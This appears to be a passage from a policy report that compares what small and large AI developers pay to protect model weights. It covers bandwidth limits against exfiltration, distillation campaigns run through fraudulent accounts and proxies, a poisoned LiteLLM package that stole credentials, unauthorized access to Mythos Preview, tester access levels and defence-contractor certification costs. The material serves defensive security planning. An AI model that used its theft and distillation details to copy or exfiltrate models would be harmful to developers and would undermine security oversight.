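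A thief could probably steal the weights faster than the table suggests, because a compressed version or only part of them might be enough. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the large service's 2.9 days to seven hours.

A limit still has some value for a large service, because a thief who used the whole connection would block customers' answers and somebody would notice. A thief who stayed at 1% of the traffic would need 289 days to take the full terabyte. But services need spare capacity for busy hours. If the limit were twice the average traffic, a thief could take the terabyte in three days without delaying any answers, unless the developer also watched for unusual traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought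 they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

Small developers have an advantage here because a service with a tenth of the traffic can operate under a limit ten times as strict. A large developer could get the same effect by splitting its service among ten sites, but it would then have to guard all of them.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that reports using these limits. Its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the company's measures against theft by attackers other than states. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) explains that these controls are meant to stop anyone from taking the complete weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, Anthropic enforces the limits in its network, whereas SL4 would require enforcing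 them in hardware. The essay finds some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though less detail is public.

### Copying a model by paying to use it

Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still pay for its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Distillation is often legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

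In the next, much larger case, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent (The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says one distillation case involved its most advanced model classes, Fable and Mythos.

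Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, names six companies. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. If they are right, some of DeepSeek's apparent skill at training models with little computing power came from copying.

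The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, the dates are a reason to treat the list with some caution.

An outbound limit can't prevent distillation, because the service has to send out the answers customers pay for. If each answer in the Alibaba case was 1,000 tokens long, the peak would have been about 35,000 tokens a second, or 3.5% of the large service's traffic in the table and 35% of the small one's. A small developer would probably notice a campaign of that size, but it might miss a smaller one that copied only what its model did best. The agencies name only models from large developers, so people who copy models may also ignore a small tenant until it has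 something worth copying.

### Catching the copiers

The developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, for example because they send similar questions or use the same networks. Counting each account's requests isn't enough. In the February case, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. This is why RAND recommends looking for anomalies across all users, as well as limiting how fast each account can use the model.

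According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies also make this difficult by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sending requests through cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of proxies. When an AI developer blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another. A small AI developer that sells through a reseller may be unable to see who its real customers are.

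The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. They also recommend exchanging information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, and subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less.

Altering the answers that suspicious accounts receive could harm honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 3,500 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 13,000 accounts, and nearly 10,000 of them would belong to honest customers. The developer would cheat those customers if it secretly gave every flagged account worse answers. People therefore have to investigate at least the doubtful cases before the developer acts.

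Monitoring costs more as traffic grows because an automated check runs on every request, but even when traffic is low, a team has to design the checks and investigate alerts. A team of ten at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Spread over a year's traffic, that is about $1.59 per million tokens for the small service and $0.16 for the large one. The developer would still pay all of these monitoring costs if the government hosted its training.

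### Could the state site serve customers too?

If the government ran the finished model for customers, it could keep the weights in one guarded place and pay for the guards. The security cost would hardly change with traffic until the site was full and the government had to build another. RAND has priced a full-size inference site at up to $345 million. If ten tenants shared such a site equally over ten years, each tenant's share would be up to about $3.5 million a year, before operating costs.

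Because the training network is isolated, the site would need a separate hall to serve customers, with its own copy of the weights and a gateway that lets only text through. The limit on data leaving that hall would still have to be high enough to allow customer traffic.

Protecting the model could also make the service less reliable. At SL5, RAND wants security to come before keeping the service running. If the system fails, for example, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. Businesses that depend on the model might not accept the resulting outages. If one site served every customer, a single power failure could also cut them all off.

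A tenant could instead keep its most capable model in the state site for internal use and a few important customers, and distil a smaller version to sell from ordinary data centres. A thief who stole from those data centres would then get a less valuable model. But smaller weights are also easier to steal, since copying out 100 gigabytes takes a tenth as long as copying out a terabyte at the same transfer rate.

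### Can a small firm buy protection from a cloud company?

A small developer can rent computing from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centres to serve customers. The cloud companies already have guarded sites and security specialists, and they spread the cost over thousands of customers. The developer pays for this security through the price of computing, so its cost grows with traffic. If a small firm pays the same price per chip as a large one, it has no disadvantage in this part of security, even without government help.

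RAND's advice supports this up to a point. It thinks small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms. At low levels of investment, home-made security tools are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. How far the argument goes depends on the security level:

- At SL2, the data centres of standard cloud companies already meet RAND's requirement for guards and controlled entry.
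- At SL3, the developer needs a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and the machines that hold the weights can't be shared with other organisations.
- At SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud service isn't enough. The developer's hardware would need at least a room of its own, which a more specialised service might provide.

A private room brings back a fixed cost at each site. If guarding a room around the clock takes ten people at $500,000 a year each, the developer pays $5 million a year whether the room is full of chips or half empty. A large developer can fill rooms in several regions, while a small one may have to choose between paying for half-empty rooms and serving all its customers from one place.

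The developer also needs its own security staff. At SL3, RAND suggests a team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the firm's headcount, whichever is larger. That is 12% of the staff in a firm of 200 and 5% in a firm of 5,000. At SL4, it suggests about 100 or more people, which would be half of the smaller firm's staff and cost $50 million a year. A cloud company could do some of this work, such as testing its buildings and looking for flaws in its software, for many developers at once. It would have more trouble deciding which of a developer's employees should be allowed to copy the weights.

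Some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, also develop their own AI models. A small developer that used their cloud services would be trusting a competitor with its weights. It could reduce this risk with contracts, or with hardware that hides the weights from the cloud company.

### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted

Confidential computing lets a program run on a machine without the machine's operator seeing the data. When a model is protected this way, the chip first creates a secret key that never leaves it. The developer checks the chip's digital proof of its identity and of the code it is running, then sends the model's weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt. The chip runs code that the developer has signed and returns only the model's answers. Administrators at the data centre would see only encrypted data.

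RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a major next step, and *AI Security Priorities* ranks it fourth in importance. Chips don't yet provide all of it. They aren't meant to withstand physical attacks, so the data centre still needs guards. *Security Architecture Overview*, a chapter of the draft SL5 standard, adds that existing systems have no mechanism to stop an attacker from leaking the weights by combining operations that are each allowed.

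Chipmakers pay to develop these features and recover the money from everyone who buys the chips. A developer's cost therefore grows with the number of chips it uses, and so with its traffic. This should suit small firms, which get the same protection per chip as large ones. But new security features take years to develop, and the SL5 chapter urges developers to talk to chipmakers before the design is final. A firm that buys hundreds of thousands of chips will have more influence over the design than one that rents a few thousand.

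Encryption matters most when the model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the machine. *Tessera* (2026), a paper on protecting models in small devices, recovered all the weights of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson computer through an ordinary interface to its memory, without exploiting any software flaw. The paper proposes decrypting the weights only inside the processor, moments before it uses them. These were small models on a small device, so the results don't show that the design would work for a frontier model spread over many chips.

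None of this hardware stops distillation. RAND points out that even its special module would not stop people from misusing legitimate access, so a developer would still need to monitor its customers.

### Comparing the three ways to serve

| Way to serve | Who pays to protect the weights? | What makes the cost grow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State site | The government, unless it charges tenants | Sites, once the first is full |
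| Cloud company | The developer, through the price of computing | Traffic, and also sites if each needs a private room |
| Encrypted hardware | The developer, through the price of chips | Traffic |

A rough calculation shows what protection costs the small service, which sends out 100,000 tokens a second, and the large one, which sends out a million. It assumes that running the model costs $5 per million tokens, the upper limit of RAND's 2024 estimate. It also assumes that protected cloud capacity or encrypted chips add 10% to this, that automated checks on requests add another 5%, and that each service uses three sites.

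| Cost per million tokens | Small service | Large service | Grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected computing | $0.50 | $0.50 | Traffic |
| Automated checks | $0.25 | $0.25 | Traffic |
| Team of ten against distillation | $1.59 | $0.16 | Neither |
| Private rooms at three sites | $4.76 | $0.48 | Sites |
| Total | $7.10 | $1.39 | |

With private rooms, the small service pays five times as much per token for security as the large one, and more than it pays to run the model. Without private rooms, the small service pays $2.34 and the large one $0.91. All of that remaining difference comes from the distillation team, and the difference would shrink if the large service needed more than ten investigators. A small developer that can buy enough protection at a price per chip is therefore at little disadvantage, except in the cost of monitoring its customers. At SL4, it may not be able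 to buy enough protection at a per-chip price.

A small tenant could also sell to fewer people. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Delaney and colleagues. With so few customers, the tenant could check each one by hand, serve them all from one room and set a much stricter limit on outbound data. But it would have fewer sales to pay for that room and the next training run.

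## What do partners, suppliers and outside testers add to the bill?

Even a developer that sells its model to only a few customers has to give other outsiders access. Some test the model for dangerous abilities, some produce its training data, and some supply the software the developer's staff use every day. The state facility could admit a few of these people, but most work elsewhere.

| Outsider | What it may see | Could it work inside the state facility? |
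| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent safety testers | Outputs, internal documents, sometimes weights | Yes |
| Government evaluators | Much the same, often before release | Yes |
| Data-labelling firms | Outputs, training data, instructions for producing it | Hardly, because they use too many people |
| Software suppliers | Whatever their software can reach, such as passwords and messages | Only for software that the facility runs |
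| Research partners | Outputs or, in some projects, weights | Yes, for work on weights |
| Early customers | Outputs | Only if the facility serves customers, and their staff would still be outside |

Government evaluators would probably be the easiest outside testers to accommodate. The think tank CEPA notes that government safety institutes have access to national security information, which could help them judge how dangerous a model's answers are. Other reviewers mainly need documents. Anthropic withheld some passages of its April 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model from the public, but planned to show them to some external reviewers. Reviewers could read such passages in a secure room at the facility.

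Data-labelling firms are much harder to accommodate. Their workers write examples for a model to learn from and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms, ten times the staff of the large firm in the worked example. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers. For eleven months, the platforms ran without the filters that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

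Data labellers may also see customers' data. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### Three levels of access for testers

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied how developers could give private testers access safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the views of 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, testers and cybersecurity specialists, gathered through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Google, which has to decide how much access to give testers of its own models, supported the project. The study covers only closed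 models and leaves out government regulators.

It uses three access levels:

| Level | What the tester gets | What this allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Finding some weaknesses |
| AL2, grey box | Also some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Drawing out abilities that ordinary questions miss |
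| AL3, white box | Weights, internal computations, training data and full development documents | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft and sabotage. For theft, they rated reading the weights high and asking the model questions medium, because a tester could use the answers for distillation. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous, since an attacker could plant a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test raise the risk at every level of access. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the researchers call them indicative.

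The study also assigns responsibility for 21 groups of security measures. Developers are solely responsible for eight and share the other 13 with testers. The study gives no cost figures, but this division suggests that developers would pay for much of the security for outside testing.

Hosting would help most at AL3. Hurel and colleagues recommend guarding against theft with secure enclaves for access to weights and workspaces that nobody can export data from, and a state facility should already have both. They cite the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, after Meta distributed the model to approved researchers. The leak would have been much less likely if Meta had required the researchers to use the weights at a guarded site. At AL1, testers can work over the internet, so hosting would save the tenant little.

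The study recommends that developers and testers agree on names for the levels of access, adopt common standards for granting and withdrawing it, and share information about incidents. RUSI's summary of the study adds that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Developers now restrict access for fear of leaks, which leaves testers without the information they need to find dangers. A tenant could cut its costs by turning testers away, but it would be more likely to miss a dangerous flaw in its model.

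### From a security scanner to Mythos Preview

In March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, a free package that connects applications to AI models, used Trivy to check their code, and the attack gave the hackers a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. The hackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

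LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They searched any computer that ran them for passwords and access keys, and sent what they found to an outside server. Users who had set their systems to install only a specific older version were safe.

One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor told Fortune that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed several AI developers' training strategies and how they choose and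 label their data. A thief could have learned these algorithmic insights without access to a training site.

In April, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. To find the model online, the group also had to guess its location, which it did using information from the Mercor breach about Anthropic's past practices, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

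The account of the forum group comes mainly from one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Anthropic's August report on what is probably the same incident, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

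A state training facility would probably not have prevented this. The hackers stole Mercor's data from Mercor, and the forum members only needed the model's answers, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped them. Better monitoring of contractors' accounts might have caught them sooner.

Stricter supplier checks might have helped too. According to *Security Architecture Overview*, an SL5 developer would list its suppliers by importance, assess them continuously and make them impose the same requirements on their own subcontractors. Here the chain ran from Anthropic to Mercor, then to LiteLLM and Trivy. Anthropic could write security terms into Mercor's contract, but makers of free packages usually sign no contract with their users. Requiring Mercor to install only fixed, previously checked versions of such packages would be more practical. It costs little and would probably have blocked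 the poisoned versions.

### What does each relationship cost?

Each partner needs a contract, a security check, restricted access to the developer's systems, and monitoring. If each of these costs $25,000 a year, each partner adds $100,000 to the developer's annual bill. A firm with 200 employees and 15 partners would then pay $1.5 million, or $7,500 per employee. A firm with 5,000 employees and 100 partners would pay $10 million, or $2,000 per employee. The large firm would pay as much per employee as the small one only if it had 375 partners, 25 times as many.

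A few relationships cost far more because they involve so many people. At DCSA's prices for civilian agencies, Secret investigations of 50,000 labelling workers would cost about $23 million, and Top Secret ones $295 million. Simple commercial checks at $50 each would cost $2.5 million but would be unlikely to catch a foreign agent. These costs grow with the amount of data a developer buys, so a small firm that needs less human feedback would pay less. But if it trains a model as large as its rival's, it may need nearly as much feedback.

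Adding partners also makes a leak more likely. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview at the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had let in. He thought this made a leak nearly inevitable. If each partner has an independent 2% annual chance of causing a leak, a firm with 15 partners has a 26% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a firm with 100 has an 87% chance. As with leaks by employees, the large firm would probably have to spend more on each partner to match the small firm's odds, which could offset some of its advantage.

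### Does a small firm depend more on its partners?

A small developer probably has fewer partners than a large one but depends more on some of them. It buys services, such as data labelling and security monitoring, that a large developer can provide for itself, and it may have only one supplier for each.

The developers' reactions to the Mercor breach show why alternative suppliers matter. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but didn't pause its projects. By July, Mercor had lost Meta but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A small developer that got all its human feedback from Mercor would have had to choose between continuing to work with it and stopping part of its training.

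A small developer would also have little influence over its supplier's security. Mercor has good reason to answer Google's questions about its systems, but much less reason to let a 200-person customer inspect them. Still, a small customer may benefit from the security that larger ones demand, as it may with the office software it buys.

A shared supplier can expose several competitors at once, and its other customers may also be a concern. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more customers in Asia, including Chinese AI developers. That would be an ordinary business decision and isn't evidence that Mercor would pass on secrets, but an American developer would want to know whether the staff on its account will also work for Chinese developers. A large developer could insist on a separate team, while a small one might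 have to divide its work among several suppliers so that none learns the whole method, and then pay for more checks.

Early customers have similar power over a small developer. If a customer that provides a third of the developer's revenue wants the model on its own premises, the developer may feel unable to refuse.

### Could testers share one entrance?

RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which reports on a May 2026 event, describes current access arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. Each developer can set its own conditions, so a testing organisation may need a separate security check for each one. A state facility could check the organisation once, give it a secure room, and let it examine any tenant's model it has permission to test.

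Suppose a testing room and its staff cost $2 million a year, and admitting one organisation costs $100,000. A tenant that had its own room and worked with five testing organisations would pay $2.5 million. If ten tenants shared a room and used the same five organisations, the room and staff might cost three times as much, but each tenant would pay $650,000.

| Yearly cost per employee | Firm of 200 | Firm of 5,000 | Gap |
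| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own testing room | $12,500 | $500 | $12,000 |
| Room shared by ten tenants | $3,250 | $130 | $3,120 |

The shared entrance would remove about three-quarters of the gap. It could also improve the tests, because without it a tenant that can't afford a safe room for AL3 access may offer only AL1. The saving would be smaller if the tenants used different testers or each insisted on repeating the checks.

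RUSI's study calls for common standards, though it doesn't propose a shared entrance. It recommends, among other measures, a compulsory assessment of a tester's own security before the tester gets access. If developers agreed to accept the same assessment, testers could avoid repeated checks without a shared building.

A shared entrance would create its own risks. An attacker who stole one tester's credentials might reach several tenants' models, so testers would need a separate account for each tenant, and each account should expire when the test ends. Testers who work for several tenants could also carry secrets from one competitor to another, as could the host's code reviewers.

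Whoever controls entry to the facility could also keep critics out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an independent testing organisation, judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. A developer or government that disliked such findings could delay the reviewer's next security check. The host could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each decision and letting someone outside the facility hear appeals.

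Foreign testers would be harder to accommodate. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. If an American facility admitted only US citizens, the institute's staff could not examine weights on site. The tenant would have to pay for another way to give them access or accept a less thorough test.

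## How have government security rules weighed on small contractors?

The comparisons so far between 200-person and 5,000-person firms rely largely on assumed figures, because AI developers don't publish security budgets that would show how costs change with size. The closest real evidence comes from US military suppliers. Foreign states try to steal from them too, and the government has estimated what its security rules cost small and larger firms. But the rules with the best cost figures protect unclassified information, so they require much less than SL5.

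### Three levels of certification

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors follow security rules, most of which already existed. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes its three levels:

| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who checks? |
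| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is more sensitive | 110 | The firm or an approved outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in critical programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | The government, every three years |

The required security level depends on the information a contractor handles, so a ten-person workshop with sensitive weapons data has to meet the same requirements as a large manufacturer with the same data. The workshop can save money by keeping the data on one part of its network and having only that part certified.

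Before CMMC, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* cites a 2022 review in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that all ten research contractors it examined were breaking the rules.

### What does certification cost per employee?

The official estimates are in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that created the current version of the program. It gives one figure for small firms and one for all larger firms. The last two columns of the table assume that a firm of 200 people counts as small and a firm of 5,000 as larger. They spread three-year costs over three years and the cost of setting up Level 3 over ten.

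| | Small firm | Larger firm | Per employee per year, firm of 200 | Per employee per year, firm of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, one year | $5,977 | $4,042 | $30 | $0.81 |
| Level 2 with self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 | $62 | $3.26 |
| Level 2 with outside assessment, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 | $174 | $7.85 |
| Level 3, setting up | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | $1,350 | $422 |
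| Level 3, running costs, one year | $490,000 | $4.12 million | $2,450 | $824 |
| Level 3, assessment, three years | $12,802 | $44,445 | $21 | $2.96 |

At Level 1, the small firm pays more than the larger one even in total. The Department of Defense assumes that small firms outsource their computer security at about $260 an hour, while larger firms use their own specialists at less than half that rate.

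The figures for Levels 1 and 2 cover the cost of proving that a firm is secure, but not the security measures themselves, because contractors should have had these in place since 2016 or 2017. Level 3 adds new measures, so its figures include the cost of buying and running them. Per employee, the small firm pays 22 times as much as the large one for an outside assessment at Level 2, but only about three times as much for everything Level 3 adds.

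Many small firms haven't yet put the older measures in place, so their bills will be higher. The SBA (2026), the federal agency that supports small businesses, estimates that the total can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Spread over three years, the higher figure comes to about $990 per employee per year in a firm of 200 and $9,900 in a firm of 20. These are upper estimates, not averages, and the SBA campaigned against the rules on behalf of small firms. It gives no comparable figure for larger firms.

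### Fixed costs and per-person costs

The official figures allow a rough estimate of the two residual costs in the earlier formula, the fixed cost f and the cost per employee v. If the two firms' yearly costs lie on a straight line, the results are:

| | f, per year | v, per employee per year | Firm size at which f equals all the per-person costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2, outside assessment | $34,700 | $0.91 | 38,000 |
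| Level 3 | $536,000 | $1,140 | 470 |
| Worked example | $50 million | $50,000 | 1,000 |

The cost of proving compliance is almost entirely fixed, while the cost of the security measures grows substantially with the size of the firm. The worked example falls between the two, which gives some support to its assumption that the small firm would pay five times as much per head after hosting. If a tenant's costs followed the same pattern as Level 3 costs, the small firm would pay about three times as much per head.

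This is weak evidence for any exact ratio. The Department of Defense got its Level 3 engineering costs from its own experts, not from firms' accounts. The ratio also depends on which firms the estimates describe. If the typical small firm has 50 employees and the typical larger one 2,000, the same method implies that a firm of 200 would pay only twice as much per employee as a firm of 5,000.

Mid-sized firms have the highest costs per employee in these estimates. A firm of 1,000 that counted as larger would pay about $6,200 per employee per year for Level 3, compared with $3,800 for the firm of 200 and $1,250 for the firm of 5,000. This is partly an artefact of the rule's assumption that every larger firm has the same total cost. But a growing company could still face this problem if it needed a complicated network and its own security team before it had enough staff to spread the cost.

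### Why did the Pentagon pause the programme?

The Pentagon began phasing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into contracts in November 2025, starting with self-assessments. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many firms that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to get an outside assessment before they could compete for contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that phase and began reviewing the whole programme. Contractors must still protect CUI and assess themselves, and the government still makes spot checks.

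The main reason for the pause was the burden on small firms, according to CSIS. In September the Pentagon was reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). The respondents chose to write in, so they may not represent all contractors. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's problems (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

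Three of those problems could also affect AI developers in a state facility.

CSIS points out that a company seeking its first defence contract may have to finance new systems, training and an assessment before it can bid, while established contractors already have compliant networks. Some contractors can later charge part of the cost to the government, but those on fixed-price contracts have to include it in their bid price. A small AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to secure its offices and vet its staff before it could train at the government facility, and it might have no model to sell for another year.

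Rules can also spread to firms that don't need them. Large contractors have increasingly required their small suppliers to meet Level 2, even when the suppliers don't handle CUI, in case they do later. A state host could make the same mistake by holding every tenant to the standard its most dangerous model requires. A tenant training a modest model would then pay for protection it doesn't need.

The third problem is a shortage of assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations in late 2025, with 633 certified assessors. The Department of Defense expected 4,452 outside assessments of larger firms in the fourth year of the programme. If small firms made up the same share of assessments as in its second-year estimate, they would need about 12,700. The rule allows 200 hours of assessors' time for a larger firm and 120 for a small one, so the total would be 2.4 million hours, roughly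 twice what 633 people could work in a year. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage and warned that granting too many waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

Far fewer companies train advanced AI models than work as government contractors, but there are also far fewer people qualified to assess an SL5 network than to assess a typical contractor's. If tenants had to find their own assessors, a large developer could book them years ahead or pay more, while a small one might have to wait. A host that employed the assessors could schedule an assessment for every tenant.

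Outside assessment itself would be cheap for AI developers. In the official estimates, it costs a small firm about $67,000 more over three years than assessing itself, or $112 per employee per year in a firm of 200. Even if an SL5 assessment cost 100 times as much, it would add about 2% to the costs of a developer that spends $500,000 a year on each employee. Contractors complied poorly when nobody checked, so letting small tenants certify themselves would be a bad way to save money.

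### Selling cloud services to the government

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets the security rules for cloud services that federal agencies use. It also affects defence contractors, because the CMMC rule requires those that keep CUI in the cloud to choose a provider that meets FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent one.

The cost of FedRAMP approval depends more on the service than on how many people the company employs. Suppose approval costs $1 million. A provider that earns $10 million from federal customers would spend 10% of that revenue on it, and one that earns $1 billion would spend 0.1%. Small contractors can still benefit from this economy of scale by renting an approved service.

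Smaller providers have also had trouble getting approval because they usually needed an agency to sponsor them. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It aims to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks and to let some providers apply without a sponsor. Automated checks could lower a small firm's costs by reducing the number of people it needs to prepare evidence, but they would do less to reduce the cost of the security measures themselves.

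A small AI developer could avoid some of the work by selling its model to agencies through a cloud company that already has approval. The developer would probably have to share revenue with that company, so part of its fixed cost would become a cost that grows with sales.

### The shortage of usable secure rooms

Small contractors that do classified work also need secure rooms. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the non-profit research organisation MITRE wrote for the Pentagon, finds that approval of these rooms can be slow and is hard to predict. Agencies are also inconsistent about accepting each other's approvals and letting firms share rooms. As a result, companies build rooms that duplicate existing ones, while subcontractors and newcomers struggle to get access to any.

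At the $1.5 million minimum price that Roeder reported, a room costs $150,000 a year when spread over ten years, excluding staff. That is $750 per employee each year in a firm of 200 and $7,500 in a firm of 20. If five firms of 20 shared one room, each would pay $1,500 per employee. Sharing suits firms that need a room for a few hours a week. AI researchers who work on a secure network all day would leave little space for other firms, so a small developer would save less by sharing.

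MITRE recommends that the Pentagon enforce sharing, keep a register of approved rooms, and open more government-run rooms where companies can read and write classified documents. It also wants fewer obstacles for companies that rent out secure rooms and networks. These proposals suggest that much of the shortage comes from how agencies apply the rules, and that building more rooms would not be enough to end it.

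The study also describes a review that could burden AI startups with foreign investors. Before a company can do classified work, the government checks whether foreign owners could influence it. Filling in the form takes months, and the review and any measures to limit that influence commonly take 40 weeks or more. The burden depends mostly on who owns the company, not on how many people work there, so a small startup with several foreign funds among its investors might have a harder review than a much larger company with simple ownership.

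MITRE collected data from 105 organisations, including 28 small contractors. Its statement that it drew on the experiences of 6,734 companies is misleading, because nearly all of those companies are clients or members of the 35 security providers and industry groups that took part. The study is good evidence that the problems exist, but weaker evidence of how many small firms they affect.

### Should small firms face lighter rules?

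*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares American security regimes to see what AI policy could learn from them. It lists eight regimes, although its stated total is seven. They include the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity grids, health records and payment cards, as well as FedRAMP and two sets of rules for government contractors.

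One principle they draw from the comparison is proportionality, which means matching requirements to each organisation's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. They warn that very strict standards could favour rich companies and keep small ones out of the market.

An organization's security risk often grows with its ability to pay for protection. A small clinic holds fewer records than a hospital chain and has less money to protect them, so both its risk and its budget justify lighter rules. But a developer with 200 employees could train a model as dangerous as one from a firm of 5,000, especially if the state supplied the computing facility. The developer would then need SL5 security on a budget suited to something much cheaper.

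Reducing the requirements for a small firm would make it the easiest place to steal a dangerous model, but keeping them leaves it with a heavier cost per employee. The government could avoid this choice by keeping the requirements and paying part of the cost. For defence contractors, CSIS suggests ten-year loans, with repayments built into contract prices or forgiven if the firm meets certain targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grants that can cover the cost of CMMC.

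Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to govern AI security, which would affect small developers differently. In the strictest, Congress would require every developer of high-risk models to meet government standards, including protection against state attackers. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. It could sort developers into tiers by the computing power they use in training, so a small firm training a very large model would get no relief for its size.

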